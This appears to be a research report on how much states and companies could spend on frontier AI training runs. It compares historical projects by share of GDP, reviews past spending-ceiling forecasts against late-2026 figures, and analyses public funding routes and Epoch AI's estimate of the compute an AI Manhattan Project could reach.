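| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Same share of US GDP today | About $130 billion a year | About $130 billion a year |

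Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation, but NASA spread the money over 14 years in a much richer country, so the two peaks took the same share of GDP. (Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to fiscal 1946. The two shares only fit together if federal spending was about 40% of GDP, which was true in 1945 but not in 1946, so the peak was probably a year earlier.)

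Other sources put Apollo's peak at 0.5%, 0.8% or 2.2%. All of these describe 1966, but they divide different sums by different totals:

| What the figure counts | Amount in 1966 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | $3.0 billion | 0.4% of GDP |
| NASA's funding, as Stine gives it | $4.5 billion | 0.55% of GDP |
| Everything NASA paid out that year | About $5.9 billion | 0.7–0.8% of GDP |
| Apollo alone | $3.0 billion | 2.2% of federal spending |

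Stine's $4.5 billion appears to leave out NASA's buildings and administration, which would explain most of the gap between 0.55% and 0.8%. For a comparison with one AI project, 0.4% is the right figure, because the 0.8% covers the whole space agency, including weather satellites and planetary probes.

"Share of GDP" is ambiguous in another way, which matters more for the AI forecasts. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, while its total cost over five years was about 1% of one year's GDP. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how much of its GDP the country spent on the project in a single year.

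### What those two projects needed

Stine argues that the bomb and the Moon landing stood out for more than their cost. Each answered a threat that politicians took seriously, had one goal that anybody could check, and produced something for the government's own use. The bomb was also developed in wartime secrecy. Its planners originally estimated a cost of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of the final cost. Even so, according to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it.

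The government had to argue for Apollo's funding in public, and Congress agreed to it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Support weakened well before the first Moon landing. Funding peaked in fiscal 1966 and had fallen by about a third by 1969, the year of the landing. The Manhattan Project ended as an organisation in 1946, but the Atomic Energy Commission took over its plants and spent far more on nuclear weapons in the following years.

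Stine's third case, the US government's energy research programme after the 1973 oil crisis, may be closer to AI. Spending averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo. But the programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private companies had to want the results. In 1980 Congress created a corporation to back synthetic fuel plants that industry would not pay for, then closed it within six years as oil prices fell. AI has a foreign rival, as the bomb and Apollo did, but like energy research it has mostly private customers and no agreed endpoint.

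### Larger efforts: two kinds of war and a railway boom

States have spent far more than 0.4% of GDP when they believed they had to, and private investors have done the same when they expected large profits.

| Effort | Peak | Share of GDP at the peak | Same share of US GDP today | How fast it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, Second World War | 1945 | About 37% | $12 trillion | To under 4% within three years |
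| US military, Cold War | 1952–53 | 14–15% | $4.6–5 trillion | To about 9% by 1960 and under 5% by the late 1970s |
| British railways, privately funded | 1847 | 6–7% | $2.0–2.3 trillion | By roughly two-thirds within three years |

The United States reached 37% only by reorganising its whole economy. The government stopped civilian car production, rationed food and petrol, conscripted millions of men and taxed the highest incomes at over 90%. It still had to borrow more than half of what it spent. Car production resumed and most rationing ended in 1945, but the top tax rate stayed above 80% until 1963.

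Cold War military spending fell much more slowly because the threat lasted. It reached its peak only with the Korean War, but Congress then kept it above 5% of GDP for about two decades without general rationing.

Nuclear weapons are the part of the Cold War budget most like a strategic technology. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimates that spending on them was 4.5% of GDP for several years after the Manhattan Project. That is probably too high, because it multiplies the weapons' average share of the defence budget from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by the size of that budget in 1952 alone (15% of GDP). In the late 1940s the whole defence budget was 4–5% of GDP, so nuclear weapons took roughly 1–1.5%. Even so, the United States spent a larger share of GDP on nuclear weapons after building the first bomb than while building it.

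Britain's railway boom happened without a foreign threat and with almost no public money. Early lines had been profitable, interest rates were low, and Parliament readily authorised new companies. Investors could buy shares with a small deposit and pay the rest in instalments. Many could not pay when these fell due, and a financial crisis in 1847 ended the boom. Many shareholders lost heavily, but the railways remained useful for over a century.

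These levels give a sense of what much larger AI budgets would demand of a country:

- **One training run.** A hundredfold increase would take half the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its peak year.
- **One developer's yearly computing bill.** A hundredfold increase would take close to the share of GDP that the United States spent on its armed forces during the Korean War.
- **National capital spending on AI infrastructure.** Merely ten times the 2026 level would be about 24% of GDP, which the United States has exceeded for a single purpose only in the Second World War.

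### How the figures became ceilings

In 2018, forecasters began to need an estimate of the most that could be spent on a training run, because training compute was growing so fast that it seemed certain to hit a limit. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about tenfold a year and more than 300,000-fold in total. OpenAI set no firm limit on spending. It noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the largest runs used machines that had cost a few million dollars, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But if compute kept growing tenfold a year and hardware prices did not fall, a run would need $1 trillion of hardware within about six years.

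The finding at first looked like a sign that powerful AI was near, *On AI and Compute* recalls, but some readers drew the opposite conclusion: such expensive growth would soon have to stop. Ryan Carey worked out when. The calculation needs only three numbers:

$$\text{years left} = \text{years per tenfold rise in cost} \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{ceiling}}{\text{cost today}}\right)$$

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind and the largest experiment of the time, at about $10 million including preparatory runs. Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiments would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even as chips got cheaper. Carey also assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, because it had spent that share of GDP on the Manhattan Project. That limit is 20,000 times the cost of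 AlphaGo Zero, or about 4.3 tenfold increases, so the trend could continue for five to six years. A company could spend perhaps $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and would reach its limit about a year earlier.

Carey's 1% is the Manhattan Project's total cost divided by one year's GDP. Using the project's peak yearly share of GDP instead would have given a ceiling of $80 billion, lower by a factor of 2.5. This hardly changes the date when training costs reach the ceiling, because costs growing tenfold a year rise by that factor in about five months. The choice of ceiling matters more when growth is slower. At the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI now reports, the same rise takes about nine months.

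The most influential ceiling on training spending came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning about money. Cotra assumed that companies would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025 and a $100 billion run by 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that for a promising enough project. Cotra assumed that spending on a single run would eventually level off at about 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which today would be $330 billion.

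Cotra chose a cap of 1% of GDP after looking at the Manhattan Project, which she put at 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo, which she put at 3.6% over its four peak years. Both figures look too high. Apollo cost only about 2.4% of 1966 GDP over all 14 years, and the Manhattan Project cost about 1% of 1945 GDP in total. The cap is lower than either of Cotra's figures, but it covers only the computing for one training run, whereas the historical totals cover everything a project bought over several years. Cotra expected a whole AI project to cost two to ten times as much as its final run, so a run at the cap would imply a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP, well above the Manhattan Project's total and possibly above the peak of the railway boom. She considered tying the cap to world output, since large companies operate in many countries, but thought coordination would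 be weaker at that scale.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line for training compute. At the cloud prices of the time, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo program in October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP in June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser thought even the Higgs figure was improbable for a single model in the near term, and concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

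For their Apollo benchmark, they give the programme's yearly cost as 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion, and cite Stine, but Stine's 2.2% is a share of federal spending. The correct share of GDP gives about $80 billion, which the trend line would have passed around February 2024 instead of October. The error does not affect their conclusion, but anyone who used the $450 billion to estimate what a state can afford would overestimate it more than fivefold.

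Earlier forecasters used the big projects to estimate where spending would stop, but Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same history to argue that it could go much higher. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected many trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centres and power before 2030. According to a summary of *Situational Awareness*, the largest training cluster would cost $20 billion to $50 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion or more in 2030, when it would use about a fifth as much electricity as the US now generates. Total AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of GDP. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this was far more than Manhattan or Apollo, but he cited the British railways and the roughly $1 trillion that telecoms companies invested between 1996 and 2001 as evidence that private investors could fund it. All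 of these sums are capital spending.

### What happened

The table compares each forecast with the situation in late 2026, using $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion as the cost of the largest known training run.

| Forecast | Ceiling or benchmark | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | $1 trillion a year | All computer hardware worldwide | AI infrastructure alone is at $1.56 trillion, by Gartner's estimate |
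| Carey, 2018 | $200 billion for a state | One run and its preparation | Largest known run is 250–400 times smaller |
| Carey, 2018 | $20 billion for a company | One run and its preparation | 25–40 times smaller |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of GDP, now $330 billion | One run | About 400–700 times smaller |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $13 billion, improbable in the near term | One run | 17–27 times smaller |
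| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $1 trillion or more by 2030 | One cluster | Amazon's Indiana site cost $35 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $1 trillion a year | National build-out | US companies are spending over $800 billion |

Forecasts about whole build-outs have held up well, and if anything the older ones were too low. American companies' capital spending on AI infrastructure passed 0.4% of GDP without a national project, probably in 2024, and has since reached about six times that share. The think tank CNAS (2024) predicted that companies could pay for very large increases in training compute without government help, and so far they have. Amazon's Indiana site also falls within the range that Aschenbrenner gave for 2026.

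No known training run has come close to the spending ceilings for single runs. Developers may have kept more expensive runs secret, but even a $3 billion run would be less than a hundredth of Cotra's cap. OpenAI's trend ended long before it could reach anyone's budget limit. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth later resumed at a slower pace. If the old trend had continued, the largest runs in mid-2025 would have used about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4.

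Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend would break, but affordability can't have been the main cause. The largest runs of 2018 to 2021 cost millions of dollars, and several companies could have paid a hundred times as much. Investors probably wanted to see results before they committed more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* likewise argues that, in more recent spending, investors prefer to scale up in steps because returns are so uncertain, and that each tenfold increase adds roughly a year between starting a project and releasing a product. Developers have also spread their computing over experiments and customers instead of putting most of it into one run.

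Cotra's near-term forecast was much more accurate than the cap might suggest. It expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Grok 4 cost about half that, at roughly $490 million. Hadshar compares this with a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong track records predicted that the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost only $35 million. GPT-4 had passed that figure by 2023. Many of these forecasters had multiplied then-current costs by a modest factor. One team mentioned that rivalry between the United States and China, or a public project like the Manhattan Project, might push spending much higher.

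Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also finds that Cotra's forecast of spending growth was close. Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which was expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year but has actually improved efficiency by around 200% a year. Developers therefore get more capability from a given budget, which is another reason they have not needed runs costing tens of billions of dollars.

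In 2018, Carey's formula implied that the cost of a training run would reach the ceiling of 1% of US GDP in five to six years. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025 and assuming costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the formula now gives a little over five years. The estimate has barely changed because costs have grown much more slowly than Carey's trend implied, and the expected growth rate is now lower.

The Manhattan Project remains the usual benchmark for a national AI project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* defines such a project partly by total investment in compute reaching the Manhattan or Apollo share of GDP, but companies now exceed that share by themselves. If the US government spent 0.4% of GDP on AI today, it would add about $130 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what American companies are already investing. That could still pay for a training run far larger than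 any known one, but only if the government concentrated the money on that run, which companies with much larger budgets have chosen not to do.

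## By what routes could a state put money behind training runs?

A share of GDP shows how much a government might spend, but not how the money would reach a developer or whether it would enlarge a training run. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, a RAND paper by Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), sets out possible futures for AI according to who pays for training. It starts from a disagreement between people who believe governments could unlock enormous economic gains and first-mover advantages by coordinating huge investments, and people who think private companies may well raise the money themselves.

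Some kinds of state support add money to training budgets, while others redirect existing computing power or only change who owns a developer.

| Route | What the state contributes | Who controls the model | Effect on training budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Chips, buildings and staff | The state | Adds public money |
| Compulsory pooling | Legal orders, with payment | The state, or companies under its direction | Mostly moves existing computing |
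| Purchase contracts | Payment for models or services | Usually the company | Adds public money |
| Loans, guarantees and tax relief | Cheaper finance | The company | Can add a lot of private money |
| Equity stakes | Cash for shares, or nothing | The company, unless the shares carry control | Adds money only if the state buys new shares |
| Allied consortium | Several states' money and resources | Mainly the leading state | Adds money if allies' contributions are new |

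### A state laboratory

A government can train a model itself. In the United States, Congress would appropriate the money, an agency would buy chips and hire researchers, and the government would own the model. This would need no new legal powers, because the Department of Energy already buys supercomputers for its national laboratories.

Those supercomputers are small by industry standards. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the combined cost of the department's Frontier and Aurora machines at about $1.7 billion. They estimate that a machine like Aurora could train a model like GPT-4 in roughly 200 days. Training a model like Grok 4 takes about 25 times as much compute, so Aurora would need nearly 14 years. The Academies suggest that the department would do best to avoid competing directly with companies on general-purpose models.

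The Pentagon's request for $46 billion in capital spending would be enough to close the hardware gap if Congress approved it, but experience is harder to buy. In notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper that calls for more public investment in AI, supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood argues that the public sector can't replicate what the AI industry has collectively done, and that investment alone won't solve its shortage of skilled people. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B shows that a government-funded institute can train a large model, but that run cost only about $14 million.

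### Compulsory pooling of private computing

A state could also order companies to pool their existing chips to train one model instead of several rival ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 10–15% of the world's AI compute and that the top five developers together use under half, so a project that took over all the compute those five use would have at most three to five times as much as OpenAI alone. It would need no new data centres, but it would take computing away from the companies' customers and experiments.

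The main US law for this is the Defense Production Act. It lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and it gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under an approved plan. It is uncertain whether those powers would cover most of a developer's computing for several months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the Act is designed around which orders companies fill first, and is less suited to directing what they do. The government must pay for what it orders, so Congress would still have to appropriate money.

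Taking over the companies would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Belfield expects that buying the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion. Buying that one company would cost more than the roughly $800 billion that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year, without adding any chips.

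### Purchase contracts

The United States has mostly let companies pay for research and then bought what they made. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a future in which this continues, with private companies directing almost all research funding and the government hoping to buy the inventions it needs.

Contracts add to a developer's budget, but so far the sums are small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about the cost of one large final training run, but the contracts pay for developing military uses of AI rather than for training new frontier models.

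A contract does more to help fund training if the government signs it before the product exists. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, on condition that regulators authorised it. Pfizer paid for development and took the risk of failure, but it knew it had a buyer. A government could similarly promise $10 billion for access to a model that finds software flaws no existing model can find. The developer could borrow against the contract, and taxpayers would pay nothing if the model failed.

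Such a contract is hard to write. Officials would have to define the capability years ahead, and by the time one company reached it, competitors might offer something similar for much less. An agency also can't legally commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a multiyear contract needs special authority. The company would normally keep the model and could sell it to others, unless the government paid for exclusive use.

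### Loans, guarantees and tax relief

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI chips and let the company borrow a larger share of their price. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar withdrew the word within hours, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. Days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had written to the White House asking for loans, guarantees and wider tax credits for the AI supply chain. As far as is publicly known, no frontier developer had a federal guarantee for its data centres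 in December 2026.

A loan guarantee lets a government support training runs without supplying the money itself. The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so they will lend more and charge less interest. Broadcom did this for Anthropic, guaranteeing $30 billion of debt for chips. The US Treasury could guarantee far larger sums.

The immediate cost to the public would also look small. Since 1990, US budget rules have counted the expected loss on a guarantee, not the amount guaranteed. Leaving out interest, the calculation is roughly:

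$$\text{budget cost} = \text{amount guaranteed} \times \text{chance of default} \times \text{share lost in a default} - \text{fees}$$

If the government guarantees $100 billion of loans, with a 10% chance of default and half the money lost in a default, the budget cost is $5 billion before fees. A $5 billion appropriation could therefore support $100 billion of capital spending. That could pay for about two million H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, more than the largest known AI data centre has.

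A default in this example would cost taxpayers $50 billion, much more than the amount budgeted. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, several developers might default at once, just as the used chips backing their loans lost most of their value. A guarantee adds computing only if lenders would have refused the loan without it. Anthropic has already borrowed tens of billions of dollars for computing with private guarantees, so any federal programme would probably replace some finance that companies could have found themselves.

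Congress has to authorise guarantees and provide money to cover their expected cost. Some loan and guarantee programmes already exist for related purposes. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The Defense Production Act also allows loans and guarantees to fix shortages in defence production. It would take a broad reading of either programme's legal authority to cover a data centre full of chips, and a large programme would almost certainly need a new law.

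Tax relief is less visible because it needs no yearly appropriation. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it. At the 21% federal tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in the first year, compared with about $0.4 billion if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The company pays more tax later, so the measure works like an interest-free loan. A loss-making developer has no tax bill to reduce and benefits mainly if its cloud supplier passes on some of the saving.

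The same law raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35%. OpenAI's letter asked the government to extend that credit to data centres and AI servers. If the credit covered all $800 billion of this year's AI capital spending, it would cost the Treasury $280 billion a year, about six times the Pentagon's request. The cost would be lower in practice because some of the spending is abroad. Most of the credit would go to projects that companies had already planned.

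### Equity stakes

When a government buys shares in a company, the company receives the cash only if the shares are new. Otherwise, the cash goes to the shares' previous owners. If the company donates new shares to the government, it receives nothing, and its other shareholders own a smaller part of the same business.

At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a donated 5% stake would give the government shares worth about $48 billion but add no money for training. If the government instead bought enough new shares to own 5%, it would pay Anthropic about $51 billion, enough to cover the company's computing bill for more than a year at the present rate.

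The US government's largest stake so far is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to convert $8.9 billion of federal funding into 9.9% of the company. According to UA.News' *Trump considers US government stake in Nvidia*, it had already granted Intel that money but not yet paid it, so the main effect of the deal was to give taxpayers shares in return for money already promised. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the stake's value at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. Intel receives none of the increase in value, and the stake is passive, so the government doesn't run the company.

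By December 2026 the Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The companies include chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing firms, but apparently no frontier AI developer. A Cato analyst told CBS News that the administration had acted without approval from Congress, whereas Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Analysts quoted by Mint said many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Democrats take control of Congress in January and will probably investigate the deals.

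Three proposals in 2026 would extend public ownership to AI developers:

- **Altman's 5%.** In July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each hand 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. This would be a donation, so it would add nothing to training budgets. In October Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund of its own, as The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported. The government would not own that fund, and shareholders still had to approve it.
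- **Sanders's 50%.** In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth about $7 trillion. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless Sanders introduces it again, and Trump could veto it even if Democrats passed it.
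- **Trump's statements.** Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported. In October he told TIME "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By December he was considering a stake in Nvidia, but he had not discussed it with the company and had said he was worried about the legal problems.

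The Sanders bill could even shrink training budgets. It would let the government spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so this money would have to come from dividends. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, so they would have to pay private shareholders another $350 billion. The total of $700 billion is nearly as much as American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year, and many AI companies make no profit. The fund's managers would also have voting power. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* lists their goals as worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not winning a race with China.

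Donating shares might still help a developer indirectly. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Lenders might also assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. Investors lent cheaply to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for decades on a similar assumption, and the government rescued them in 2008. If lenders made the same assumption about an AI developer, the donated shares would work partly like a loan guarantee, but Congress would not have voted on the risk. Sanders tried to prevent this by banning the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could change the law.

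### A consortium of allied states

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies pay for frontier training together, in partnership with companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that worked, they would pay for a larger cluster, and private projects might eventually join. Allies would get access to the model over the internet or through licensed companies that held secure copies. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but allies could influence it by threatening to leave.

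US law lets the president sign cost-sharing agreements with allies for joint defence projects, though Congress has to appropriate the American share. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon estimated in 2012 that development cost about $55 billion, and most of the rest of the programme's cost was for buying some 2,450 aircraft. Belfield's figure of $400 billion for initial research and development is closer to the cost of the whole programme. The partner countries contributed roughly $5 billion to development. If allies paid a similar share of an AI project, they would increase the American budget by only about a tenth.

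Allies could contribute more in other ways. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. Belfield thinks these resources give them some leverage, because they could threaten to use them in a project of their own. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. The yearly amount would be about half of Anthropic's current annual computing bill.

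A later proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), would go ahead without American leadership. It argues that "bridge powers", capable countries other than the two leaders, could feasibly build frontier models together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty. Belfield is more doubtful, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence. Belfield rates a US-led allied project as more legitimate, safer and more peaceful than a private or purely American one, but the hardest of the three to achieve.

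### Is a national project likely?

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2027 or 2028, but he doesn't predict outright nationalisation. He thinks the government's relationship with developers might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, makes a security argument for government involvement. Gladstone's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, found American data centres badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. They described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for months, and warned that some existing sites might be impossible to secure later. If this is right, a government may have to get involved even when companies can pay for everything.

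Belfield agrees that companies are unlikely to adopt the strictest security on their own, since background checks and windowless offices would drive away staff. But a government can require security without owning the model or paying for its training. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this kind of arrangement "soft nationalization" in 2024. They expect the state to gain control gradually through regulation, contracts and oversight, because this is cheaper and less disruptive than taking over the companies.

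Events in 2026 fit that prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the administration's voluntary safety accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, though, and he could reply that governments often do little until a crisis and then act quickly, as they did when Covid-19 spread in early 2020.

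In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to imagine that by 2035 an American developer builds an AI that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, they put the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system at 34%. The experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, and the average range of uncertainty ran from 11% to 61%.

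The participants thought the less coercive routes were more likely. They gave a 14% chance to a consortium of several laboratories, 9% to a contract with one company, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalisation and 3% to legal compulsion. Their reasons for expecting a project included the military threat from China, but some thought a speed-up in AI research might not attract enough attention for the government to act in time.

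History gives little guidance, because the share of efforts led by government depends on which past cases are compared. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that the government had led 78% of very expensive American projects but only 23% of important past advances in AI. Weighting their five historical categories equally gave 59%, well above what the participants believed. There were only eleven participants, and discussion hardly changed their minds.

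These probabilities concern government control of a project, not public spending on it. A project counted as government-led if officials decided when training started and stopped, and if the government acquired the finished model. A project could meet both conditions even if companies supplied nearly all the chips and money. Belfield considers that kind of arrangement more likely than a fully state-run one, because investors are already willing to pay and the government would rather use their money than replace it with public funds.

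## How large a training run could a national project pay for?

If the US government spent the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on NASA at the height of Apollo, it could pay for a training run costing 50 to 100 times as much as the largest on public record. It could also get a run of about that size without buying any chips, by making the leading developers pool the ones they already use. The size of the run therefore depends more on how much of the country's computing goes to it than on how much public money the government adds.

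The best-known estimate comes from a July 2025 Epoch AI article on a possible AI Manhattan Project. Starting from national capital spending, Epoch AI calculated that the United States could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known at the time.

### Epoch AI's calculation

1. **Money.** The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. This is 0.8% of US GDP each year, the share that went to the whole of NASA at its peak. Hardware takes 80% of the money.
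2. **Chips.** A dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2e10 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Later chips give 30% more for the same money each year. After three years the project has machines with a peak speed of 1.7e22 FLOP per second, equal to about 17 million H100s.
3. **Time.** The machines all work on one run for 100 days and achieve 40% of their peak speed.
4. **Number format.** The run stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which is less precise but doubles the speed of the chips.

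Multiplying these together gives:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 244 \times 10^{9} \times 2.2 \times 10^{10} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The arithmetic is right, but the result is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-4's training run. The article says about 10,000 times, which matches its headline figure of 2e29 FLOP instead. Spending on Apollo alone peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and a budget of that size would halve the result to about 6e28 FLOP.

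The second estimate involves no public money. Epoch AI valued the AI training hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and extrapolated Nvidia's sales, which implied that American companies would buy about $230 billion of new hardware each year. The country would then have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch says that pooling them for 100 days would give about 3e29 FLOP, but with the 40% utilisation and 8-bit format of the first estimate, the result is about 1.9e29. Reaching 3e29 would take an implausibly high 65% utilisation for a run of that size. The headline figure of 2e29 is therefore close to what the second estimate should have given, and about 70% above the first.

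The 40% utilisation may also be too high for a modern run. Denain and Wu assume only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that phase generating attempts at tasks. If the project spent half of its 100 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would fall from 1.2e29 to about 7e28.

On the other hand, the run could last longer than 100 days. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that the useful limit is about nine months. If a run has to finish by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older algorithms and chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much for the money, the best length is:

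$$\frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 0.71 \text{ years} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

A run of that length on the same machines would reach about 3e29 FLOP and keep them from other work for most of a year.

### Where the 500-fold gain comes from

A 500-fold increase is about nine doublings. The table divides these doublings by cause, starting from the xAI site where Grok 3 was trained. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts that site's hardware cost at $7 billion in March 2025.

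| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Using all US AI hardware of mid-2025 ($99 billion) instead of one site's ($7 billion) | 14 | 3.8 |
| Enlarging that stock to $586 billion | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Better chips | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2 | 1.0 |
| Fuller use of the machines, less a higher price per chip | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Rounding up from 1.2e29 to the 2e29 headline | 1.7 | 0.8 |
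| **Total** | **About 500** | **9** |

The largest factor comes from concentrating existing machines. Epoch AI estimates that pooling alone would make the largest run four or five times larger, if the project gave that run the same share of its computing as companies give theirs. The remaining factor of about three comes from giving that run all of the project's computing.

Most of the second-largest factor would have happened without public money. The $244 billion a year that the project would spend is almost the same as the $230 billion that Epoch expected companies to spend. If the government bought chips on top of what companies bought, and the factories could supply both, the national stock would be roughly twice as large. New public money can therefore account for about one doubling, and the other eight would have to come from control over private machines or from technical progress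 that companies were already paying for.

A private developer can switch to 8-bit numbers as easily as a state can, and some already have. If Grok 3's successors use them, a comparison with those models should leave out the doubling from this switch.

### The same budget against late-2026 spending

American companies have invested much more than Epoch expected, so $244 billion a year looks less impressive than it did in July 2025, though how much less depends on the budget.

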